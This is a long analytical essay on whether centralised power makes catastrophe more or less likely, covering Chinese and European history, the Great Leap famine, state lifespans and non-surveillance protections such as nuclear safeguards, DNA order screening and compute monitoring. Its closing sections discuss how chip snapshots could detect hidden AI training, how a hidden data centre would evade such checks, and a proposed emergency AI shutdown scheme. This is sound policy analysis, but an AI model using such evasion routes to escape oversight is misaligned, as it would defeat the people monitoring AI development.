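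Official records can exaggerate population losses. They show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million.

It is also hard to tell how much of the damage central rule caused. Steppe invasions gave China a reason to unite, but they were also deadlier than most invasions Europe faced, so a divided China might have lost just as many people to the Mongols. Ko and colleagues do report that population swings looked similar in the two regions when both had empires, before about 400, and when both were divided, from 400 to 600. That suggests that the political system mattered, but the evidence is weak because there is only one population estimate every 50 to 200 years.

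The Black Death was Europe's only continent-wide population collapse after the fall of Rome. Having many armies did nothing to stop the disease, so Europe's resilience to invasion gives little reason to expect similar resilience to engineered pathogens.

### Whether geography decided who united

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, asked whether China would have united without the threat from the steppe. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's march. In their simulation, every hexagon is an independent state in 1000 BC. States then fight over neighbouring hexagons for 500 rounds of five years each, and fertile land attracts more wars. If states *i* and *j* fight, the chance that *i* wins is

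Yᵢ / [(Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + r)]

*Y* is the total farming capacity of a state's land, and *r* measures how much mountains, heat or cold obstruct the attacker. If two equal states fight on ground where *r* is 2, each has a one-in-six chance of winning, and two-thirds of their wars change nothing. Border hexagons can also break away.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured how unified a region was by squaring each state's share of it and adding the results. A region held by one state scores 1, and a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. Over 30 simulations, China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds and ended close to 1. Europe was still at about 0.2 after 500 rounds.

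China still united first when the simulation removed the mountains, seas and harsh climates that slow armies down, because its best farmland forms a compact block. It also united first when all land was equally fertile, because Europe's mountains lie between its main regions while China's are mostly at the edges. The two regions united at a similar pace only when the simulation removed both the obstacles and the differences in fertility.

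The steppe threat may therefore have strengthened a tendency that China already had. But the simulation leaves out a lot and produces nothing like the Mongol Empire.

This result makes the comparison between China and Europe more useful, because if geography largely determined which regions united, China's crises can't be the main reason it had a central government. But geography can also affect harvests, trade and invasions directly, so it is still hard to isolate the effect of central rule.

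### The Great Leap famine

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 shows in more detail how a central decision can kill people. It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, and killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. By then the state controlled food production and distribution. It had banned private grain stores and private trade, and it stopped peasants from moving to places with more food.

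Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that rural areas still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest. They estimated that an average of 804 would have prevented mass deaths and that 1,871 was enough for heavy labour and healthy children, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years.

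Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests. It took a larger share from productive regions and did not adjust the quota when a harvest failed. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The state expects a bad harvest one year in five, and sets quotas that would give everyone the same amount on average.

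| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Fixed transfer | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | −106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | −29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | +134 | 134 | 134 |

In a bad year, region A grows the most food and is the only place that goes hungry. The total harvest is 336 tons, so an equal division would give each place 112 tons, which is enough for everyone.

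Officials had exaggerated harvests during the famine, so Meng and colleagues reconstructed production from weather, soil, land area and population. They also checked their results by using the 1990 census to see how many people born around the time of the famine had survived in each county, and found the same pattern. They roughly estimate that the fixed quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Other causes may explain the rest, such as the political zeal of local leaders, to which another study attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths.

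The government was slow to correct its mistake. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, and a committee of about seven people made nearly all decisions about quotas. Political purges had removed many of the statisticians, and Mao had cut the committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine, but the government ignored his warning when it set quotas that autumn. The state began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after many of the victims had died. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

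Fixed quotas had a purpose, because if the state had taken less whenever a village reported a poor harvest, every village would have had a reason to report one. Satellites could solve this problem by measuring crops directly. But better data would have helped only if the leaders had believed it, and they dismissed the warnings they did receive.

Central control of grain did not always lead to famine. China kept much the same system after the famine, but the state cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965 and let households store food again. Later harvests sometimes fell by 5 to 10 per cent per person without causing a famine, though none fell by as much as the 15 per cent of 1959. A larger margin for error and local stores probably made the system much safer.

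### How long states last

One famine is not enough evidence to judge whether centralised states generally fail sooner. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) looked for patterns in the lifespans of premodern states using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The study covers 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying rises much faster, doubling every six or seven years.

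The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, thinks that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether it survives them. This fits the finding that risk rises with age, but the lifespans alone don't show what weakens a state.

The levelling off may be partly due to survivorship. Suppose half of all states have a 1 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half have a 0.2 per cent chance. The average risk starts at 0.6 per cent. After 200 years most of the weaker states have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.33 per cent, although no state has become safer. The rise over the first 200 years is more informative, because survivorship would push the average risk down.

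Modern states may follow a different pattern. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in some countries the risk of political change was high at first, then low, and later high again.

CSER, the Cambridge research centre that published the underlying data, offers a strict definition in which a state ends when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even then, the end could be a mass collapse or a conquest that most farmers barely noticed. The definition matters particularly for China, because its dynasties usually lasted no more than about three centuries but the empire survived until 1912.

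Luke Kemp, who worked on the Scheffer study and co-wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, makes a broader argument in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), which draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he calls states built on domination "Goliaths" and blames their collapse on runaway oligarchy.

The average state lasted 326 years, but the largest lasted only 155, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Goliath's Curse*. If a state's risk of ending were constant over time, an average state would have a 74 per cent chance of surviving a century, and one of the largest would have a 52 per cent chance.

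But large states aren't always centralised. Many old empires left most governing to local rulers, while a small city-state could control its people closely. So although large states ended sooner in this comparison, it doesn't show whether concentrated power was the cause.

Computer models suggest two reasons why large states might fail. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30 per cent of states collapse from within and their neighbours absorb the rest. All the largest empires collapse from within, since few rivals are strong enough to conquer them. In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) model factions that choose whether to accept the ruler or rebel. A little discontent is normally harmless, but it can bring down a state where political inequality has built up. In their model, a state is least stable when its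 leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak didn't have precise historical data to test this, so it remains a hypothesis.

Kemp also argues that ordinary people often benefited from collapse. The Tyee (2025) reports his claim that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell, and that in some collapses little changed except that the tax collectors disappeared. Ko and colleagues, by contrast, associate the fall of Rome with economic collapse across Europe. Both could be right, because if fewer people shared the same land, the survivors could have eaten better even though the fall had killed many others. Skeletons from later generations would not show how many died.

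Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse* (2026) points out that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record, as Kemp acknowledges. This gap makes any claim about how ordinary people fared much less certain than a claim about when a dynasty ended. The Tyee adds that Goliaths tend to revive after they fall, so the freedom that follows a collapse may not last.

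### Growth and disasters under autocracy and democracy

Modern records are far better, but they mostly compare autocracies with democracies. That comparison is an imperfect measure of centralisation, since a democracy can run everything from its capital and a dictator can leave a lot to the provinces. It is still relevant because fewer people in an autocracy can stop a ruler's mistake. Sah predicted that concentrated power would make a society's fortunes more variable without necessarily making them worse on average.

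In 2002 the economists Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested this idea and found that growth varied more among autocracies. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found more direct evidence that individual rulers matter. In a 2005 study, they examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. Growth changed after autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies.

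Disasters also seem to be deadlier under autocracies. The economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. Rich countries also had fewer deaths, although disasters struck them as often as poor ones. Autocrats can hide deaths more easily, so the true gap between democracies and autocracies may be larger. But an autocracy that grows quickly could save lives by becoming rich, so the lower death toll in democracies doesn't show which system is safer in the long run.

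*Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel, 2026) reviews three decades of research and finds "moderate" evidence that democracies manage crises and long-term risks better. Merkel credits open information, accountable leaders and a public more willing to cooperate. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which exists to promote democracy, commissioned the review, so its overall conclusion warrants some caution.

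In the same review, Merkel finds strong evidence that people who feel threatened become more willing to accept strong leaders and fewer civil liberties, and moderate evidence that threats lead governments to expand executive power. Danger can therefore cause centralisation, as it may have done in China. If so, centralised countries will suffer more disasters than others even if centralisation does no harm, because they faced more danger to begin with.

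### The long fall in murder

Europe's murder records are the best historical evidence that stronger states can make people safer. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected hundreds of local estimates of murder rates going back to the Middle Ages, drawn from sources such as court rolls and coroners' records. In the late Middle Ages, typical rates were about 20 to 50 murders a year per 100,000 people. By the mid-twentieth century, the rate in most of western Europe was about one.

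The sociologist Norbert Elias offered a popular explanation. As kings gained a monopoly on force, nobles had to compete for favour at court instead of fighting private wars, and people took their disputes to judges instead of starting feuds. Over generations, they also learned to control their tempers. On this account, a strong state protects its people by making private revenge dangerous and unnecessary.

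The benefit was very large. In a country of 10 million people, a fall in the annual murder rate from 30 per 100,000 people to one saves 2,900 lives a year, or 290,000 in a century.

This benefit is comparable even to the worst harm in the Chinese record, the famine, which killed between 2.5 and 7 per cent of a population of about 650 million. If the murder rate fell from 30 per 100,000 a year to one, it would have to stay there for about 90 to 240 years to save the same share of a population. Several European countries have had rates close to one for more than a century. A state that keeps order for generations can therefore save about as many lives as a catastrophe on that scale would take, and most states never cause one.

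Centralisation alone doesn't explain the timing of the decline, however. Murder fell steeply in the Low Countries, although the Dutch Republic was a loose union of provinces with a weak central government. It stayed common for much longer in Italy, where some cities had large police forces. The ability to punish people was evidently not enough to reduce murder. Courts that people trusted enough to use may have mattered more, and a small or loosely governed state can provide those too.

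Better medicine also explains part of the fall in murder, particularly the later part, because many medieval victims died of wounds that a modern surgeon could treat. But medicine could do little for a deep stab wound before the nineteenth century, and by then murder in England had already fallen by more than nine-tenths. That decline also came before England had a modern police force or surveillance cameras. It supports having a state that can enforce the law, but it doesn't show that the state needs to watch everyone.

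### Poland-Lithuania and the danger of a weak centre

A state can also fail because its centre is too weak. In the early seventeenth century, the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest countries in Europe. Nobles elected its king. Under a rule called the *liberum veto*, any deputy in their parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and cancel everything it had passed.

From 1652 deputies used this power more and more often. If a parliament has 200 deputies and each has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a session has a 13 per cent chance of succeeding. In practice, passing a law could be even harder, because a foreign government needed to bribe only one deputy. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763.

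The Commonwealth therefore couldn't raise taxes for a proper army. A settlement in 1717 limited its forces to about 24,000 men, and it often had fewer. Prussia had far fewer people but about 80,000 soldiers by 1740. Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the Commonwealth's constitution, including the veto, because it kept their neighbour helpless.

In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of Poland-Lithuania's territory. The loss finally led to serious reform. A new constitution in 1791 abolished the veto held by each member of parliament and strengthened the government, but Russia invaded the following year. After two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

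Defenders of central authority can fairly say that the Commonwealth let too many people block decisions and gave too few the power to make them. Its nobles saw the veto as protection against tyranny, and for a long time it did protect them from their own king, but it also left them unable to resist three foreign monarchs.

Still, Poland-Lithuania differed from the fragmented Europe in Ko and colleagues' model, where several states each have an army near a different frontier. The Commonwealth was a single large state with long borders and enemies on several sides, but it lacked the resources of an empire and had no army strong enough to face any of those enemies.

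A weak central government isn't always fatal either. Switzerland had hardly any central government and remained independent until 1798, helped by its mountains and by neighbours who were often more interested in fighting over other things. The Dutch Republic survived for two centuries, partly because its provinces could pay for a strong navy, even though they argued about it. The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had flat borders and three expanding neighbours. A stronger king might have saved it, but he might also have fought a larger war and lost.

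### From old empires to a monitored state

Three hundred states provide much less evidence than three hundred unrelated experiments would, because the states' histories are connected. Chinese dynasties inherited one another's institutions, and neighbouring states often fell to the same invader. China and Europe amount to one comparison, however many decades of data there are.

Technology has also changed some of the reasons why empires failed. Ko and colleagues cite an eleventh-century Chinese scholar who calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies for an 18-day march and three for a 31-day march. In their model, the difficulty of supplying distant armies makes an empire bad at defending two distant frontiers. If β falls from 4 to zero in the earlier example, so that armies can fight equally well anywhere, the empire can stop both invasions at a cost of 1, while two separate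 states still pay 2 between them. Aircraft and missiles haven't brought β to zero, but they have removed much of the advantage of being divided.

A modern government can also know far more than an emperor could, which could help it avoid some of the kinds of collapse seen in history. If surveillance keeps bad governments in power, as Caplan fears, the short lifespans of old empires are a poor guide to how long a tyranny with modern surveillance might last.

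Scheffer accepts that today's societies differ from those in his study but doubts that they are immune to the same problems. In a University of Exeter announcement, he argues that climate extremes could worsen scarcity and a sense of unfairness, which may still lead to discontent and violence. This is plausible because monitoring doesn't produce food or distribute it fairly, but the survival data don't measure how strong these effects would be today.

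No state has ever ruled the whole world. In 1961 China went from exporting grain to importing it, which helped it recover from famine. A world government whose mistakes caused famine everywhere would have nobody to buy grain from.

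## Protection without watching everyone

Bostrom writes that people trying to protect civilisation might be wise to start with partial solutions rather than freedom tags. Examples include tracking important biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and making it easier for whistleblowers to report dangerous work. He cautions that such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

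### Watching materials instead of people

If an attack needs something scarce, a government can monitor the supply instead of the population. If only 1,000 facilities in the world can make a dangerous material, even a fairly inaccurate test produces few enough false alarms that inspectors can visit every site it flags. This avoids most of the base-rate problem of testing billions of people.

Controlling a material also works whatever the attacker wants. Even someone who doesn't fear prison can't build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. People who never handle these materials keep their privacy.

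These advantages disappear as the material becomes common. A government can check ten suppliers closely, but supply control becomes a weakest-link problem when there are thousands, because one of them is likely to sell to someone it should have refused. If the ingredients are glass, metal and batteries, the government would have to watch nearly everyone, since nearly everyone buys them.

### How surveillance ended smallpox

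Health workers can also watch for a disease without monitoring the rest of people's lives. The severe form of smallpox killed about 30 per cent of those who caught it. The global eradication programme that began in 1967 initially aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of every country's population, but this didn't work in the worst-affected countries. Breman (2021) reports in *Smallpox* that health workers in India and in West and Central Africa gave more vaccinations than there were people, but smallpox kept spreading because much of the vaccine was of poor quality.

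In eastern Nigeria, the American epidemiologist William Foege tried to predict where smallpox would spread next and vaccinated people there. His team contained the outbreak within two weeks by vaccinating only 7 to 8 per cent of the population, according to the Lasker Foundation's *William Foege*. The method became known as surveillance and containment. Field workers searched for cases village by village, and the programme offered rewards for reporting them. When workers found a patient, they isolated the person at or near home, under guard day and night, until the scabs fell off. They then vaccinated the patient's contacts and everyone living within five kilometres.

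At one time 150,000 field workers were searching the Indian subcontinent for smallpox cases, because official figures missed most of them. In Bangladesh, fewer than 5 per cent of cases had appeared in official reports before the programme began. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) reports that the region had its last cases in May 1970, much sooner than expected. The world's last naturally transmitted case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

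The programme was intrusive for patients and their neighbours, but the intrusion ended when the outbreak did. It also worked without a powerful central authority. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) describes it as a collection of national programmes, which Foege called "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth". The World Health Organization tested vaccine quality, spread the methods that worked and pressed reluctant countries to adopt them.

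Smallpox was unusually easy to watch for. Its rash was obvious, nobody carried it without symptoms, and it infected only humans. *Avian Influenza* attributes the quick containment of SARS in 2003 to a similar advantage, since patients weren't contagious before they had recognisable symptoms. People with influenza are contagious before that point, so isolating the sick works less well.

Isolating people with symptoms stops working when people with few or no symptoms cause too many of the infections. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and health workers isolate everyone with clear symptoms before they infect anybody. If people with few or no symptoms cause a fifth of infections, each case leads to 0.6 new ones (3 × 0.2), and the outbreak dies out. If they cause half of infections, each case leads to 1.5 new ones, and the outbreak keeps growing. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation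 of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* also concludes that targeting people with symptoms can't by itself control a disease that spreads fast and largely through people with few symptoms.

Disease surveillance works the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, which gives it a major advantage over watching for plotters. But an engineered virus might be harder to spot than smallpox.

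The smallpox virus has itself become a scarce material. Governments cut the number of laboratories holding it from 76 to six by 1980, and only two are known to have it today, one in Russia and one in the United States. Experts inspect both every two years. Having fewer laboratories also means fewer accidents like the one that caused an outbreak in Birmingham, England, in 1978. But Breman reports that after scientists built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA, others began to worry that a terrorist could recreate smallpox. If that is possible, guarding the two remaining collections is no longer enough.

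### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq's hidden programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has inspected nuclear materials around the world for decades. States declare what they have, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. For many years the system's main weakness was that inspectors concentrated on what states declared.

Iraq exploited this weakness. It had accepted inspections, but after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit a much more intrusive mission, inspectors found that it had been secretly enriching uranium. According to the IAEA, Iraqi officials removed equipment from the sites after the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved, and photographs of that equipment helped to expose the programme. Some of Iraq's violations had taken place in facilities that were already under safeguards. At a meeting of the agency's Board of Governors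 that year, Australia's delegate said that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium in such facilities, according to the IAEA record.

The press had speculated about a secret programme for years, but according to an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, there was no hard information, and national sources held what little more there was. IAEA inspectors received edited versions of it only after the war. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the discovery and events in North Korea led to a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access so that they can look for undeclared work.

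States don't have to accept the protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) says that the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states is in peaceful use, a finding known as the "broader conclusion". It was still evaluating another 63 states that had the protocol in force. The agency can in theory demand a special inspection anywhere in a country with a full safeguards agreement. But Kelley, who was an inspector in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that it has effectively forfeited this right by almost never using it. He explains that such a demand could cause a major diplomatic crisis.

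Iran shows how quickly even close monitoring can end. Inspectors used to visit its nuclear facilities almost daily. Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the damaged sites since (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By November 2026, nobody outside Iran could verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, but this hadn't restored access.

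The Business Times adds that military action against Iran has twice followed the agency's findings, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext for the strikes. Whether or not that accusation is fair, a state that expects inspections to help its enemies choose targets has a strong reason to refuse them.

Correct findings don't guarantee a sensible response either. Kelley writes that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

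Safeguards make it harder to divert nuclear material unnoticed, and they do this without monitoring the public. However, they don't limit the arsenals of states that already have nuclear weapons, and they would be useless against the "easy nukes" that Bostrom imagines.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many researchers buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Bostrom would go further and have only a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

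In the United States, a 2024 policy required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen their orders, but it didn't cover other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 proposed to make screening compulsory. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

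Voluntary screening leaves a gap because a customer whom one company refuses can try another. If companies with four-fifths of the market screen their orders, they may therefore stop fewer than four-fifths of attackers. Bostrom makes a similar point about laboratory security, where people with bad intentions can look for a country with laxer rules. A White House plan of July 2025 called for companies to share information about suspicious customers, but this would help only among the companies that take part. Laboratory machines that print DNA could also let more people avoid the companies.

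Screening software also has to be updated as biology advances. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that artificial intelligence could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The makers of those tools issued updates that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins.

These gaps make screening a poor defence against a patient expert, but it could still stop many amateurs. If 100 people a year tried to order something dangerous and only ten knew how to avoid the checks, screening could stop the other 90 with little loss of privacy. Screening would be much less useful if one success could kill billions, since any one of the remaining ten might be enough.

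### Monitoring large AI training runs

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A few companies design nearly all of these chips, one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the best ones, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. A government could therefore find out who is training a powerful model by tracking the chips.

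Current rules mostly rely on developers to report their own work. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). A law that California passed in September 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order required reports to the federal government at that same threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

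Yonadav Shavit proposed a stricter system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would then check whether the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the training the chips' owner had declared. If a secret project used one in every hundred chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

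But inspectors can only sample the chips they know about. A country with a hidden data centre would evade the system, as Iraq once evaded nuclear safeguards, and chips are much easier to smuggle than a uranium plant.

Thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing. If the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch more and more people, and eventually the chips needed would no longer be scarce.

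Monitoring training runs has an advantage over freedom tags because it subjects powerful people to scrutiny. Company leaders who wanted to build an AI secretly loyal to them would need a large training run, and inspectors could ask what it was for. But monitoring training does nothing to stop people misusing a model that a company has already released for anyone to download.

### Steering invention towards protection

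Governments and funders can try to influence what people invent and when, instead of policing access to dangerous technology. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) recommends speeding up the development of technologies that make a risky one safer, defend against its misuse or replace it. Solar power, for example, reduces climate change by replacing coal.

The order of inventions can matter even if people will eventually make all of them. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster each month until a defence is ready. The total chance of disaster is about 21 per cent if the defence takes 24 months and about 17 per cent if it takes 18. Bostrom disagrees with scientists who sometimes defend their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. He replies that if the work really made no difference to when a discovery arrived, it would be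 a waste of time and money anyway.

Steering research requires some idea of where it is leading, so Ćirković wants a map of possible technologies. He suggests methods that engineers already use to compare projects, in which experts score each option on several criteria and combine the scores, allowing for uncertainty. But no formula can determine how much weight each criterion deserves. If experts give a project 8 out of 10 for protection and 4 for danger, subtracting danger from protection gives +4 if the two count equally, but −4 if danger counts three times as much.

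He expects critics to say the map would be too complex, especially for harms that work through society, such as a technology that distorts public debate. He admits that past misjudgements of what was possible, such as Orville Wright's, don't prove that anyone can draw the map. A map of the next few steps in one field seems much more realistic than a map of all technology, and it could be enough for funders to see which defences are urgent.

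Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a version of this idea in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to build protections that don't need an authority to decide who is dangerous, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, secure software and open systems for checking facts. He argues that freedom does well where defence is easy, for example in mountainous Switzerland.

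The main difficulty is that few technologies are purely defensive. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to attack, since it has less to fear from retaliation. Encryption protects both dissidents and plotters. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) makes the same point about AI. A program that recognises unusual network activity can help a defender spot an intruder or help the intruder look normal, and one that predicts protein shapes can help design medicines or poisons.

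They also argue that attack is often easier to organise than defence, because an attacker can exploit one existing weakness while defenders may have to coordinate many people and keep adapting. If so, giving everyone the same general-purpose tool could favour attackers even though most users are peaceful.

Still, technologies differ greatly in how much they help attackers. An air filter, for example, is hard to use as a weapon. Funders can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully, though this is easier with filters and masks than with AI. Steering invention also does nothing about dangers for which no defence is possible.

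### Resilience, and harms that allow no recovery

If restrictions fail, a society can still limit the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that it will have to. As a model with a given ability becomes cheaper to build, more people can build one, and keeping that ability from everyone who would misuse it becomes harder. The paper recommends measures that discourage harmful uses, stop them from causing harm, or help people recover afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be criminal penalties, better software and paper copies of patients' records.

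Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that governments should generally prefer resilience to restricting who can have AI. Restrictions are hard to enforce, and they may leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw affects everybody. The best place to stop an attack may also be far from the AI that helped prepare it, because safeguards inside a model are limited by the information available there. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider has a better chance of finding out because it sees thousands of copies and the link they contain.

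Resilience works especially well when people can learn from each failure. If every attack teaches defenders enough to halve the damage from the next one, the total damage never exceeds twice that of the first. But this limit doesn't help if the first attack kills everyone. Critics of relying on resilience therefore want restrictions on anything that could do irreversible harm, even if they accept resilience for fraud and ordinary hacking.

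Some resilience comes from limiting damage, though, rather than recovering from it. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters, masks and ultraviolet light prevented 70 per cent of infections, each case would lead to only 0.9 new ones and the outbreak would shrink. This would work even against a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, where isolating the sick might fail. Partial success could also matter, since halving the death toll of a pandemic that would otherwise kill 20 per cent of humanity would bring it below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

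Such protection has to be in place before it is needed, and somebody has to pay for it in years when nothing happens. Filters also don't help against bombs, so a city facing easy nukes would need a different kind of resilience, such as spreading its people over a much larger area.

### Citizens who watch the authorities

Some kinds of monitoring share the power to watch among many people. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin prefers the second city because he expects cameras to spread regardless of the law and thinks people can stay free if they can watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them.

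Video recorded by ordinary people has sometimes helped hold police to account. In 2020 a teenager filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and the officer was later convicted of murder. But Schneier has argued that equal access to information doesn't make people equally powerful. A police officer can arrest a citizen because of something the officer learns, while a citizen with information about an officer usually needs help from a court or a newspaper.

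Brin's second city would also give every criminal the same view as the police. In Mexico City, the Guzmán cartel had to hire a hacker to follow an FBI official through the streets. If the cameras had been open to anyone, the cartel could have followed the official without paying a hacker. Public access would be even more dangerous in a system that looks for engineered pathogens or simple bombs, because the pictures could teach viewers how to make them. It is safer to make officials' conduct public, such as how often they search people's messages and whether they have permission.

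Colleagues can also watch one another without cameras. A plot that needs many people is already hard to keep secret, and better protection for whistleblowers could make it harder still. Whistleblowers can expose officials and executives as well as terrorists, but they can't catch somebody who works alone.

Bostrom mentions another way to divide the work in a note to his article. When software flagged a suspicious scene, the system would hide the identities of the people in it and show it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The police would see the original only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the police would see about 3 per cent of innocent scenes. But dividing a decision among many people gives little protection against a mistake they all share. If prejudice against some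 visible group raised each citizen's chance of error to 10 per cent, the police would see about 55 per cent of innocent scenes involving that group.

In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin proposed a way to shut down AI in an emergency, with control divided among three international bodies. Large AI chips would stop working unless all three bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover every such chip in the world or none of them, so nobody could use the system to shut down only a rival. It also wouldn't require anyone to monitor what people were doing with their computers. But any one of the three bodies could stop the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance per year of doing so without good reason, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 14 per cent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures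 would reduce that to less than 1 per cent, but it would also make it harder to shut AI down in a real emergency.
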